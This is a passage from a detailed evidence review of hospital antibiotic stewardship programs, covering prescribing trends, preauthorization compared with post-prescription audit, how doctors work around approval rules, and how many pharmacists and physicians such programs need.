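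The share of patients with an infection related to their health care, however, fell from 3.2% in 2015 to 2.6% in 2023, according to HealthDay's *2015 to 2023 saw decline in health care associated infections* (2026). That should have reduced the need for antibiotics, though a drop of 0.6 points can't have mattered much. Sicker patients still plausibly explain part of why antibiotic use stayed level, but nobody has shown how much.

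### What a one-day count misses

This kind of survey records only whether a patient is on any antibiotic. If the pharmacist in the vancomycin example persuades the ward doctor to stop the drug but the patient stays on a second antibiotic, the survey still counts that patient. It also counts a patient who switches from an extended-spectrum drug to a standard one, which is the change the INSPIRE trials aimed for.

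It is tempting to add that the count ignores how long treatment lasts, but this is only partly true. For hospital patients as a group, roughly:

share on antibiotics on a given day = days on antibiotics in hospital ÷ all days in hospital

Shorter treatment doesn't always lower the share of hospital patients who are on antibiotics on a given day. If patients stay 10 days and spend 5 of them on antibiotics, half are on treatment on a typical day. If stewardship cuts treatment to 4 days and they still stay for 10, the share drops to 40%. If they also go home after 8 days, it is 50% again, although each patient has had less of the drug. The daily count also misses any days of treatment saved after discharge.

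Canadian data show how much the choice of measure can matter. Canada's accreditation body made stewardship a requirement in 2013. *Antimicrobial use in Canadian acute-care hospitals* reports that, in one-day surveys at the 18 hospitals that took part every time, 39.2% of patients were on antimicrobials in 2009 and 39.9% in 2017. By this measure, Canada looks much like the United States. But *Antimicrobial use among adult inpatients at hospital sites*, which uses the amounts of antibiotics dispensed, found that total use fell by 12% between 2009 and 2016, a decline the one-day surveys did not show. The two studies cover different sets of hospitals, and the second covers only adults, so they may not conflict.

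Prescribing can also improve without decreasing. In a CDC-funded randomized trial at 10 US hospitals, stewardship teams reviewed the antibiotics patients were due to take home. The hospitals started the reviews at different times, so researchers could compare those already doing them with those still waiting. Neither the amount of prescribing at discharge nor the length of treatment fell, but patients with common, uncomplicated infections got the best treatment more often.

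Keino and colleagues therefore warn against treating the level total as evidence that stewardship didn't work. They argue that large reductions may be difficult and that lower use "alone may not reflect optimized use", as CIDRAP quotes them. They think programs would do better to target particular patient groups and wards.

The warning is fair, but some unnecessary treatment should still show up in a one-day count. For instance, Fridkin and colleagues found patients without symptoms being treated for urinary infections, and many of them probably needed no antibiotic. If hospitals had stopped most treatment of this kind, fewer patients would have been on antibiotics in 2023, unless sicker patients made up the difference. So the surveys are weak evidence about whether doctors now choose better drugs, and somewhat stronger evidence that hospitals haven't eliminated much unneeded treatment.

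### Did doctors just switch drugs?

Doctors seem to have offset much of the fall in fluoroquinolone use by prescribing later cephalosporins instead. Fluoroquinolone use fell by 6.4 points between the surveys, while use of the later cephalosporins rose by 6.3. The figures match so closely partly by chance, since a patient can receive both and use of other drugs changed too. But the two classes treat many of the same infections, including pneumonia and urinary infections, so a doctor who avoids one will often prescribe the other.

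*Effect of Reduced Fluoroquinolone Use on Cephalosporin Use* tracked the change monthly at 159 institutions from June 2018 to July 2021. Each month, fluoroquinolone use fell by 1.18 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days, while cephalosporin use rose more, by 1.70. The COVID-19 pandemic may have added to the rise, because it filled hospitals with pneumonia patients during the last year and a half of the study.

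The pattern also predates the mandates. *Prevalence of Antimicrobial Use in US Hospital Patients, 2011 vs. 2015* (Magill 2018) compared two earlier surveys and found that increased use of some drugs had offset reductions in others.

Switching drugs may still have helped patients. The Food and Drug Administration had warned about the side effects of fluoroquinolones, and Keino and colleagues think that both the warnings and stewardship probably contributed to the decline in their use. It is unclear how much stewardship contributed, since few of the Michigan programs targeted these drugs. The benefit for resistance is probably smaller than a 70% fall in fluoroquinolone use would suggest, because one broad-spectrum drug has replaced another.

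A fall in the use of one antibiotic class doesn't have to be fully offset by a rise in another. In Canada, fluoroquinolone use also fell, but cephalosporin use rose by proportionately less, so total use went down.

### Which programs went with lower use?

If programs differ so much in substance, hospitals with stronger ones should use fewer antibiotics. Thure, Patel and colleagues (2026), at the Tennessee Department of Health, tested this with data from 2023. They calculated each hospital's SAAR for all antibacterial drugs on its adult wards and compared hospitals that met each CDC priority with those that didn't. They left out tracking because the study included only hospitals with a SAAR, all of which had submitted their data.

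Hospitals that met more of the five remaining priorities had lower ratios on average. The mean SAAR was 1.13 for hospitals with up to two, 1.07 for those with three or four, and 1.01 for those with all five. That is the expected order, but the p-value was 0.31, meaning that differences this large would turn up by chance about 31% of the time if the number of priorities made no difference. Some individual features did better:

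| Feature of the program | Mean SAAR with it | Mean SAAR without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the accountability priority (physician and pharmacist lead together) | 1.02 | 1.14 | 0.035 |
| Physician with a completed infectious disease fellowship | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.004 |
| Pharmacist with a stewardship certificate | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.027 |
| Treatment recommendations plus both preauthorization and audit and feedback | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.014 |

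The largest gap was between hospitals with and without a fellowship-trained physician. Those with one used 4% less than predicted and the others 10% more, so the first group's ratio of actual to predicted use was about 13% lower. The last row is consistent with the Cochrane finding that restriction works better when combined with enablement. The action and reporting priorities as a whole were also associated with lower ratios, but not significantly.

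This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers say their small sample may have hidden other associations. They also tested many features, and when there are many tests, a few will usually have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Only the result for fellowship-trained physicians would remain significant after a strict correction for, say, ten tests. Even that result may not be due to the physicians, because large teaching hospitals can hire such specialists more easily and also differ from small hospitals in other ways that the SAAR's prediction only partly accounts for.

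Leadership commitment showed no association with the SAAR, although it spread more than any other element between 2014 and 2024. Hospital leaders still matter, since somebody has to approve the specialist's salary. But a hospital can meet this priority with a line in a job description and still give the pharmacist too few hours, or side with the surgeon whenever the two disagree.

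## How much authority did stewardship teams need?

Doernberg, Abbo and colleagues surveyed 244 US programs in the summer of 2016 for *Essential Resources and Strategies for Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2018). They found that 81% used preauthorization and 84% used audit and feedback. When a reviewer and the treating doctors disagreed, 57% of the programs that practiced audit deferred to the doctors, 14% required a consultation, and 18% had no official policy. Only five programs (2%) could override the treating doctors.

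Most of these teams still had some power. Since 81% of programs used one method and 84% used the other, at least 65% must have used both. Such a team can refuse vancomycin when a doctor first orders it, but can only give advice when it reviews the prescription days later. Stewardship teams seem to have managed without the power to override doctors at the later review. The evidence on refusing drugs at the first order is more mixed, though on balance it favors keeping that power for a short list of drugs.

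The survey provides little evidence about which method works. After adjustment for staffing and other methods, programs that practiced audit and feedback had 3.9 times the odds of reporting a success, such as lower antibiotic use or lower costs. The odds ratio for preauthorization was 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.31 to 2.14, so preauthorization could have helped, hurt or made no difference. Only 12% of the people invited replied, about three-quarters of respondents worked at hospitals with academic ties, and nobody checked the successes they reported.

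### Four community hospitals

Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019) set out to compare the two methods directly in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*. They chose four North Carolina hospitals, with 102 to 425 beds, that had not yet used either method. Each hospital would use one method for six months, take a month off, and then use the other for six months, with two hospitals starting on each. Because every hospital tried both, lasting differences between hospitals, such as more cooperative surgeons, should have roughly canceled out.

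The hospitals never began strict preauthorization because their leaders were convinced that clinicians didn't want anyone restricting their prescriptions, and because they wouldn't adopt the rule without infectious disease specialists constantly on call. The researchers substituted a weaker version, in which the patient could have the first dose but a pharmacist had to approve the rest. It applied on weekdays from 7 am to 6 pm, and nobody evaluated orders placed at night or on weekends. In the other six months, the pharmacist reviewed each prescription about 72 hours after the order. Both methods covered only vancomycin, piperacillin-tazobactam (a broad-spectrum penicillin combination) and certain carbapenems, a class of very broad-spectrum drugs.

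Even these milder rules needed approval from pharmacy leaders and the committee that governs drug use, and at three hospitals they also went before the medical executive committee. Getting the program approved took a median of 95 days. The pharmacists could not begin reviewing doctors' orders until senior committees gave them the authority.

| Measure | Approval after the first dose | Review after about 72 hours |
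|---|---|---|
| Admissions reviewed | 1,456 | 1,236 |
| Culture results available at review | 27.7% | 52.8% |
| Drug judged inappropriate | 20.4% | 41.0% |
| Pharmacist advised stopping or narrowing treatment | 13.0% | 29.1% |
| Pharmacist advised a different dose | 15.9% | 9.6% |
| Doctor followed the advice in full | 64.1% | 53.5% |
| Change in total antibiotic use from a year earlier, in days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days (95% confidence interval) | +4.4 (−55.8 to 64.7) | −40.1 (−71.7 to −8.6) |

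Pharmacists found inappropriate use twice as often at the later review as at the early one, probably because more culture results were back by then. Doctors followed advice from the early review more often, but more of that advice was about doses, and a doctor can change a dose without admitting that the drug was the wrong choice.

Total antibiotic use fell by about 4% during the review periods and didn't fall under the weaker approval rule. The trial doesn't establish that review was better, because the confidence interval for the approval rule includes an equally large fall. The results also call for caution because the hospitals had volunteered, a grant paid for the pharmacists' time, and no second reviewer checked the pharmacists' judgments of what was inappropriate.

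Still, this is close to a test of advice alone, since the pharmacists could not overrule anyone. They had an average of 2.7 hours' training and intervened for only 31% of eligible patients across the two methods, so a 4% fall under those conditions is encouraging.

In surveys at the end of each period, 25 of 80 clinicians (31.3%) admitted choosing a different antibiotic at least once to avoid the pharmacist. The figure was 25.6% after the approval periods and 37.8% after the review periods, though with about 40 answers in each group the difference could easily be chance. Being blocked can't have been the only reason, because they also did this during the review periods, when the pharmacist could only give advice. Avoidance was also easy, because the pharmacists were watching only three kinds of drug.

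### Johns Hopkins and the University of Pennsylvania

Large teaching hospitals have the specialists to run strict preauthorization. Two of them compared it with later review, and their results appear to contradict each other.

At Johns Hopkins, Pranita Tamma and colleagues assigned two medical teams to preauthorization and two to review, then swapped them after four months. *The State of Stewardship Research* (Buckel, 2017) describes both arrangements. Under preauthorization, the antibiotic needed approval from a clinical pharmacist or an infectious diseases trainee. Under review, two members of the stewardship team went over patients who had been on antibiotics for at least 48 hours, at an in-person meeting held at the same time every weekday.

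Patients under review received less treatment, with a median of 6 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days against 8 under preauthorization, according to Healio's *Post-prescription review associated with fewer days of antibiotic therapy* (2016). The researchers also checked how often treatment departed from the hospital's guidelines:

| Treatment not following guidelines | Preauthorization | Review |
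|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 34% | 41% |
| Day 3 | 57% | 36% |

Preauthorization led to better first choices, but by the third day more than half of the treatment under it no longer followed guidelines. Whoever approves an order has no reason to look at it again when new results arrive. Buckel notes that rates of *C. difficile* infection, length of stay and deaths did not differ between the groups.

The hospital in the Pennsylvania study already relied on preauthorization. In June 2009 its stewardship program stopped requiring approval for three broad-spectrum drugs (vancomycin, cefepime and piperacillin-tazobactam) and instead audited their use every weekday. In *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship*, Mehta, Haynes and colleagues (2014) compared the two years before the change with the two years after, covering 55,336 patients. They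 reported that antibiotic use and length of stay both increased significantly.

The word "increased" needs some care, because the main figures describe trends. Jenkins (2015), in *Prior Authorization versus Prospective Audit with Provider Feedback*, gives the details for drugs with broad activity against Gram-negative bacteria. Their use had been falling by 4.00 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days each month and then rose by 0.80 a month, a change in trend of 4.80. For all antimicrobials, the earlier trend was −9.75 a month and the reported increase was 9.65. Read in the same way, this means:

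−9.75 + 9.65 = −0.10 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days each month

So total use probably leveled off rather than rose. A fall of 9.75 days a month adds up to 234 days over two years. No hospital can keep that up for long, so some of the leveling off might have happened anyway.

Jenkins also looks at the drugs that stayed restricted throughout. If lifting the approval rule caused the change, their use should have continued as before. Use of the other broad-spectrum antibiotics did, but antifungal use, which had been falling, began to rise. Something else at the hospital may therefore have been pushing up use.

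Differences in design help reconcile the two studies. The Hopkins study compared both methods running at the same time, while the Pennsylvania study compared one hospital before and after it switched. The Hopkins reviewers considered patients on any antibiotic in four teams, whereas the Pennsylvania audit covered three drugs across a whole hospital. The Pennsylvania hospital also gave up an approval rule under which use had been falling steadily. Both results fit the view that approval keeps some inappropriate treatment from starting and review shortens treatment that has gone on too long. If so, auditing a few drugs is a poor replacement for an approval rule that is working, but a thorough daily review can do more than approval alone.

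Tamma and her colleagues favor using both review and preauthorization, and would put review first only where a hospital can't afford both. Jenkins also thinks the methods complement each other. The best evidence for combining them comes from a randomized trial in 15 community hospitals, cited by Anderson and colleagues. Antibiotic use fell most where hospitals had both review and specialists to oversee strict preauthorization. Cochrane also found that restriction worked better alongside enablement.

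Losing preauthorization doesn't always cause serious harm, though. Large urban hospitals in Alberta stopped all their stewardship work, including preauthorization, in May 2022 and didn't start a pilot audit until January 2023. *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing* (Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues, 2024) found that use of the restricted drugs rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. When the audit began, pharmacists thought 9.8% of patients needed some intervention.

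### How doctors got around the rules

Doctors learn the limits of approval rules and sometimes work around them. *Evaluation of Antimicrobial Therapy Orders Circumventing an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (LaRosa, Fishman and colleagues, 2007) examined orders at an academic medical center where restricted drugs needed approval only between 8 am and 10 pm. In the first hour after 10 pm, restricted drugs made up 57.0% of antimicrobial orders, compared with 49.9% at other times. The paper concluded that some doctors were waiting until they no longer needed approval, a tactic known as "stealth dosing."

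LaRosa and colleagues also checked whether patients were still on the drug the next day. Among surgical patients, 60.0% of those with orders placed between 10 and 11 pm stayed on it, compared with 98.1% of those with orders placed in the previous hour. For other patients the figures were 70.8% and 84.2%. They infer that the late orders were more often unnecessary. That is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the stewardship team had already approved the earlier orders and had little reason to stop them the next morning. The rise in restricted orders just after 10 pm is better evidence of evasion, although it was only seven percentage points at one hospital.

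Doctors can also satisfy a rule by changing what they write in the chart. *A pseudo-outbreak of nosocomial infections* (Calfee, Brooks and colleagues, 2003) describes a university hospital where the recorded rate of hospital-acquired infections abruptly rose by 30% and stayed up. Investigators looked for an outbreak and found none. The rise had begun in the same month and on the same wards as a new antibiotic management program, months before antibiotic use changed much. It also affected all four major body sites, whereas a real outbreak often involves one bacterium or one kind of infection.

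The explanation was in how the hospital counted infections. More of the new cases were based on the treating doctor's diagnosis rather than on specific clinical criteria. Calfee and colleagues concluded that doctors had become more willing to record an infection because doing so justified the antibiotic they wanted to give. The rule made the hospital's data less reliable before it had much effect on prescribing. A stewardship team that judged prescriptions only by the diagnosis in the chart would have thought prescribing had improved.

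Full compliance can cause problems too. Rahal, Urban and colleagues (1998) studied a hospital that restricted nearly all use of cephalosporins to control a resistant strain of *Klebsiella*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and bloodstream infections. The resistant *Klebsiella* became significantly less common. But *Antibiotic controls* (1999), a commentary on the study, points out that doctors turned to imipenem, a carbapenem. Imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas* rose by 68.7%. An editorial published with the study compared this to squeezing a balloon.

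Rahal and colleagues still considered the restriction a success. All but one of the resistant *Pseudomonas* samples remained treatable with other antibiotics, and by the researchers' count, multiply-resistant bacteria had decreased overall within a year. They may well be right about that hospital, but a team watching only cephalosporins and *Klebsiella* would have missed the resistant *Pseudomonas*. Whoever restricts one drug also has to track its likely substitutes, as the national shift from fluoroquinolones to cephalosporins also shows.

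### What got doctors to follow advice

Teams without the power to override doctors still got most of their advice accepted, at least where specialists gave it in person. The best-known method is "handshake" stewardship, in which an infectious disease physician and a pharmacist review all antimicrobial orders and then discuss them with the doctors on the wards. A team at Children's Hospital Colorado pioneered it, at first three days a week and later five. Antimicrobial use across that hospital was still down after five years, according to *Mixed methods evaluation of handshake antimicrobial stewardship on adult inpatient medicine floors* (Neuner, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023).

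Neuner and colleagues studied the same method on 13 adult medical floors at Barnes-Jewish Hospital, a large teaching hospital in St. Louis. In the first year, the pair made 1,558 recommendations, more than a third of them to stop a drug. Doctors accepted 80% of the recommendations. Acceptance was highest for advice on improving doses (95%) and lowest for advice about diagnostic tests (58%). Fewer than half of the residents and staff physicians surveyed replied, but about nine in ten of those who did found the recommendations helpful always or most of the time.

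Total antibiotic use on the floors didn't change significantly. Vancomycin use fell from 78 to 70 days of therapy per 1,000 days that patients were present, and use of meropenem, a carbapenem, fell from 24 to 17. Doctors used more of some other antibiotics, including amoxicillin-clavulanate, a common penicillin combination. The shift may well have been an improvement, but Neuner and colleagues didn't measure whether the new prescriptions were more appropriate. They suspect that one or two visits a week to each medical service were too few, especially with more than 200 doctors to reach.

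Barnes-Jewish already had preauthorization and a 72-hour audit for selected drugs, so its results show only what personal contact adds to a program with some power to refuse.

The adviser's role may also affect whether doctors accept the advice. At the University of Alberta Hospital in Edmonton, physicians, pharmacists and supervised trainees audited prescriptions for six restricted drugs, and doctors fully accepted 82% of 731 recommendations. In *How does the antimicrobial stewardship provider role affect prospective audit and feedback*, Hammond, Kabbani and colleagues (2024) found that the odds of acceptance were 2.09 times as high when a physician gave advice alone as when a physician and pharmacist gave it together. If doctors accepted 80% of the pair's advice, at that ratio they would accept about 89% of the lone physician's.

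Oddly, physicians paired with a pharmacist had their advice accepted less often than physicians working alone. The pharmacist may sometimes have delivered the pair's advice, or the pairs may have handled harder cases. Physicians also did better than pharmacists working alone, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The kind of advice made a clearer difference. The odds of acceptance for recommendations to stop a drug were only 0.39 times the odds for recommendations to change it.

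The Edmonton auditors always left a note in the chart and also spoke to or messaged someone on the treating team who could act on it. In the North Carolina hospitals, doctors fully followed 53.5% of the advice given at later review, and the pharmacists discussed only about 2% of these cases in person. The hospitals differed in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap in how often doctors followed advice to personal contact, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if personal contact helped.

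Drug use doesn't always fall when doctors accept a stewardship team's advice. Cosgrove's *Evaluation of postprescription review and feedback* reports a trial of the same review at five academic hospitals. Reviewers judged 27.3% of 1,429 courses of treatment unjustified, and doctors accepted their advice for two-thirds of those. Yet use of the drugs fell at only two of the five hospitals, both with established stewardship programs, and rose at two others. A team can persuade doctors to change individual patients' treatment while other doctors start the same drug for new patients.

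Persuasion may also need constant repetition. *Impact of a post-prescription audit and feedback antimicrobial stewardship intervention* describes a university hospital where infectious disease specialists gave face-to-face advice on carbapenems for six months. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 11% in the first month but later rose by 14.9%, apparently once the visits stopped.

### Letting the first day go ahead

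A hospital can also let doctors start a drug without approval and require approval only to continue it. Barnes-Jewish did this in September 2019 for a few restricted drugs, replacing strict preauthorization. Any doctor could order up to 24 hours' supply. After that, only an infectious disease prescriber could continue the drug, with a new order. The stewardship team received an alert for every initial order and reviewed it within a day.

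This removes the main safety objection to preauthorization, that a very sick patient might wait for a first dose. It also leaves doctors little reason to wait until 10 pm to place an order. In *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process*, Smith, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) reviewed 149 orders over eight months and found that 88% met the hospital's criteria. Nobody placed a second short order to get around the limit.

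Of 34 patients who moved from the initial order to a specialist's, 8 received their next dose at least 90 minutes late, and the median delay among those 8 was about four hours. Two of the delays had a recorded medical or practical reason. The study by Smith and colleagues had no comparison group. It also covered rarely used drugs, with about 14 orders a month, so a hospital would need far more specialist time to handle vancomycin this way.

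Anderson's hospitals also allowed a first dose, but use did not fall. The Barnes-Jewish rule was stricter because the drug stopped unless a specialist took over the order. Doctors could still act first in an emergency, but specialists made the final decision.

### The minimum that the evidence supports

No trial has randomly assigned which stewardship teams can override doctors, so any estimate of the minimum authority a team needs is a judgment. That minimum doesn't seem to include a general power to override the treating doctor. Very few programs have that power, and prescribing improved without it at Johns Hopkins and, more modestly, in North Carolina. The doctors in the INSPIRE trials could also override every prompt.

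A team needs the right to see every relevant prescription, chart and test result, and to contact the doctor responsible without an invitation. The hospital has to grant this formally, as the 95 days in North Carolina illustrate. Doctors should also have to record a reason when they decline advice, because otherwise the committee can't tell a good objection from a habit. At Edmonton, a reason was recorded in the chart for only 121 prescriptions, and in 80% of those it was simply the treating team's preference.

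A short list of drugs that need approval is also worth having, with the first dose or first day exempt. The case is strongest for drugs that are scarce, dangerous, or among the last that still work against resistant bacteria. *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs*, a survey of US children's hospitals, found that 53% of programs named audit and feedback as their main strategy and only 5% named preauthorization. But 86% of the programs that relied mainly on audit still required approval for carbapenems. This shows that even teams that prefer persuasion rarely rely on it alone, though it doesn't prove that the restriction works.

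Jenkins and Tamma (2021), in *Thinking Beyond the "Core" Antibiotic Stewardship Interventions*, object that both methods put responsibility in the wrong place. Doctors often see them as "big brother," and if a team has to correct an order, something has already gone wrong. Jenkins and Tamma would rather change the conditions in which doctors prescribe. At one hospital, the laboratory stopped automatically displaying positive urine cultures from inpatients without catheters, and doctors who strongly suspected an infection had to phone for the result. Treatment of patients who had bacteria in their urine but no symptoms fell by 36%, without apparent harm.

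This approach needs authority over order forms, test reports and default settings rather than over individual doctors. A stewardship team usually can't change a laboratory's reports by itself, so it needs a committee that can. The evidence for this approach is still limited, and Jenkins and Tamma accept that some audit and preauthorization may always be necessary.

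## How many staff did stewardship take?

Recommendations for a 300-bed hospital range from about 1.2 to 3.75 full-time staff, counting pharmacists and physicians together. US hospitals of roughly that size reported having about one. The evidence for any particular number is weak because it comes mostly from surveys and expert opinion. The best study of how staffing affects an in-house hospital program dates from the 1970s and concerns infection control, which means preventing patients from catching infections in hospital.

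### What infection control learned in the 1970s

American hospitals had been setting up infection control programs since the 1950s. In 1974 the CDC began the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial (hospital-acquired) Infection Control, or SENIC, to find out whether these programs had lowered infection rates and which of their features mattered (Haley, Quade et al., *The SENIC Project*, 1980).

The researchers sent hospitals a questionnaire and scored each one on surveillance (how it counted infections) and control (what it did to prevent them). They used the two scores to sort hospitals into 16 groups, so the sample would include both strong and weak programs. They then estimated infection rates among 339,044 randomly selected patients at 338 hospitals, according to *Progress report on the evaluation of the efficacy of infection surveillance* (1981). Some patients had entered hospital in 1970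 and the rest in 1975 or 1976, so the researchers could see how rates had changed.

They looked for infections in the medical records instead of relying on each hospital's own count. This was wise, because a hospital with more infection control staff may find more of its infections. *Hospital Context Determinants of Variability in Healthcare-Associated Infection Prevalence*, a much later study, found higher recorded infection rates in hospitals with more of these staff per bed. Better detection could explain that, or hospitals with a lot of infections may have hired more people.

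In *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections* (1985), Haley, Culver and colleagues reported that the most effective programs had reduced their hospitals' infection rates by 32%. Where programs were not effective, rates rose by 18% between 1970 and 1976. The effective programs had four things in common:

- organized surveillance and control
- one infection control nurse for every 250 beds
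- a trained and "effectual" infection control physician
- a system for reporting infection rates to the surgeons

CDC's *Public Health Focus* (1992) reports that the features that mattered varied with the type of infection, and that only 0.2% of hospitals had a program that worked against all four major types. Haley and his colleagues therefore estimated that programs were preventing only 6% of the country's roughly 2 million hospital infections, and could prevent another 26% if every hospital adopted the best kind of program.

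SENIC was not a randomized trial, and hospitals that hired a nurse and trained a physician may have been improving in other ways. The researchers adjusted for other characteristics of the hospitals and their patients, but adjustment cannot fully account for such improvements. Still, the study compared infection rates over time in a large national sample, which is better evidence on staffing than any available for stewardship.

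The follow-up is at least as instructive. Haley, Morgan and colleagues (1985), in *Update from the SENIC project*, surveyed hospitals again in 1983:

| Feature | 1976 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| One infection control nurse per 250 beds | 22% | 57% |
| Surveillance of surgical wound infections | 90% | 79% |
| Surgeons told their own infection rates | 19% | 13% |
| Estimated share of infections prevented nationally | 6% | 9% |

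The share of hospitals with a trained physician remained low, at 15%. Hospitals hired many nurses, cut back on feedback to surgeons, and prevented only slightly more infections. More hospitals had effective programs against urinary infections, bloodstream infections and pneumonia, but not against surgical wound infections. SENIC had found that feedback to surgeons mattered for surgical wound infections.

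The 9% seems to be estimated from the programs' features rather than from a new count of infections, so it isn't independent evidence that the nurses were not enough. But stewardship followed a similar pattern, with reporting back to prescribers lagging far behind the basic Core Elements.

Infection control was also cheap. According to CDC's account, a program cost $60,000 per 250 beds in 1985 dollars, or $243 million nationwide, while hospital infections cost about $4 billion. A program paid for itself if it prevented about 6% of infections, roughly what American programs achieved in the mid-1970s. Preventing 32% would have saved about five times the cost.

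### More hours and more audits

The main evidence on stewardship staffing comes from a 2016 survey by Doernberg and colleagues. The odds that a program reported a success were 1.48 times as high for each additional 0.5 full-time equivalent of pharmacist and physician time (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.07). A success meant that the program had demonstrated lower costs, lower antibiotic use or fewer resistant bacteria in the past two years.

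An odds ratio of 1.48 sounds larger than it is. Since 85% of programs reported a success, a typical program's odds were about 5.7 to 1:

0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5.7

5.7 × 1.48 ≈ 8.4

8.4 ÷ (8.4 + 1) ≈ 0.89

Adding half a full-time position would therefore raise that program's chance of success from 85% to about 89%. A program with a lower starting chance would gain more.

The extra time seems to help partly because it lets a program do audit and feedback. Of programs with less than 0.5 FTE, 60% did it, compared with 86% of those with 0.5 to 1.0 FTE and 93% of those with more than 1.5. Among programs without audit and feedback, 84% gave a lack of pharmacist or physician time as a reason.

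When Doernberg and colleagues took into account which methods each program used, the odds ratio for the link between staffing and success fell from 1.48 to 1.36. It was no longer statistically significant, but it had not dropped by much, so extra staff probably help in ways other than audit and feedback. The figures therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that audit and feedback accounts for most of the link.

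Programs with more staff may report more success partly because they have people to produce the evidence. The survey asked what programs had demonstrated, and a program can't demonstrate a saving unless somebody has time to calculate it. Hospital leaders could also be giving more staff to programs that already look successful. The link between staffing and success did hold when the researchers counted only lower antibiotic use as a success. But the survey got few replies and nobody checked the answers, so it is better evidence that understaffed teams skip audits than that a given number of staff will improve prescribing.

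Pharmacists did most of the daily work, averaging 19.5 hours a week on audit and feedback, compared with 4.5 for physicians. Each extra 0.5 FTE of pharmacist time was associated with 1.58 times the odds of success. For physicians the figure was 1.23, but the confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 2.89, so the survey gives little indication of how many physician hours a program needs. SENIC and the Tennessee comparison of antibiotic use both found that a trained physician mattered, though that may have more to do with expertise than hours.

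### Staffing a 300-bed hospital

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, tried to calculate how many people the work requires. Deresinski (2017) describes the method in *How Many Personnel Are Required for Antimicrobial Stewardship?* A working group listed the tasks of a stewardship program and gave each a time value. Staff at 12 facilities then recorded their stewardship work for one five-day week. In essence, the calculation was:

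staff needed = total time for all the tasks ÷ working time of one full-time employee

The median result was 1.1 pharmacists per 100 occupied beds. Patient care, mostly audit and feedback, took 70% of the pharmacists' time, and managing the program took the other 30%. The group recommended 1.0 pharmacist and 0.25 physician per 100 occupied beds. None of the 12 facilities had more than one stewardship pharmacist, although the largest averaged 418 patients a day and would have needed about four by that standard.

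One pharmacist per 100 beds leaves limited time for each patient. Seventy percent of a 40-hour week is 28 hours, or about 17 minutes per occupied bed. If half the patients are on antibiotics, as in the CDC's surveys, the pharmacist has about 34 minutes a week for each of them, including time to read the chart, check the test results and reach the doctor.

A 300-bed hospital with every bed occupied would need 3 pharmacists and 0.75 of a physician. Hospitals are rarely full, so the table also shows the result at an assumed 70% occupancy. Doernberg and colleagues recommended a much lower minimum, and so does the Canadian guidance, which is three pharmacists and one physician per 1,000 beds. The last row comes from *Human resources for antimicrobial stewardship* (Pumtong, Anuratpanich and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research on stewardship staffing up to November 2025.

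| Basis, for a 300-bed hospital | Pharmacist FTE | Physician FTE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Health Administration, all beds occupied | 3.0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Veterans Health Administration, 70% occupied | 2.1 | 0.53 | 2.6 |
| Minimum recommended by Doernberg and colleagues (100 to 300 beds) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Canadian guidance | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Average reported to Doernberg and colleagues (100 to 300 beds) | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
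| Average in Pumtong and colleagues (100 to 300 beds) | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

By the Veterans Health Administration's figures, a 300-bed hospital should have three or four times the staff that hospitals with 100 to 300 beds reported. The comparison is slightly unfair because a 300-bed hospital is at the top of that group. But even hospitals with 301 to 500 beds averaged only 1.15 FTE, less than half of what a 300-bed hospital should have by the same figures.

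The two US recommendations differ so much because they were meant to answer different questions. Doernberg and colleagues added up the staff programs had and the staff respondents said they needed, and a task force of infectious disease physicians then agreed on a minimum. People who have run a program on 0.87 FTE may ask for another half-time position because that is what they think they can get. Deresinski similarly objects to setting staffing levels by comparing hospitals, because the comparison mostly shows how understaffed they all are.

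The Veterans Health Administration's method avoids that problem but has others. It measures how long a list of tasks takes, not whether patients do better when staff complete the whole list. If a working group adds tasks to the list, the estimate of staff needed rises. The data also cover only one week and exclude clinics, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

Pumtong and colleagues' review is little help in choosing between the recommendations. Only seven of its 50 studies, including the US survey, reported FTE figures, and all seven came from high-income countries. Larger hospitals generally had more staff, but not in proportion to their beds. Pharmacist time averaged 0.35 FTE in hospitals with 100 to 300 beds, 0.26 in those with 301 to 500, and 0.83 in those with 501 to 1,000. The dip in the middle group probably doesn't mean that those hospitals need less pharmacist time than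 smaller ones, because the studies covered different kinds of hospitals in different countries, and many didn't define what counted as stewardship work.

The averages may also be too high, because the review found signs of publication bias and well-resourced programs are probably more likely to publish. Pumtong and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support any definite staffing benchmark.

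American professional societies have been slow to recommend staffing levels for stewardship programs. In 2019, Greene, Nesbitt and Nelson called for minimum staffing recommendations in *Antimicrobial stewardship staffing*. In May 2026, *Guidance for the Knowledge and Skills required for Antimicrobial Stewardship Leaders*, by Holubar, Bhowmick and colleagues, set out what program leaders should know but left staffing levels to future publications.

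### Protected time and data analysts

Infection control has had staffing ratios for decades, but its experts now think that counting beds isn't enough to set staffing levels. Talbot, Baliga and colleagues argue this in *SHEA/APIC/IDSA/PIDS multisociety position paper* (2025), written for four professional societies. Hospitals have become larger and more complex since SENIC, and they now also run many outpatient clinics. When one large health system measured its infection control work, it arrived at a ratio of one specialist per 69 beds, more than three times SENIC's ratio.

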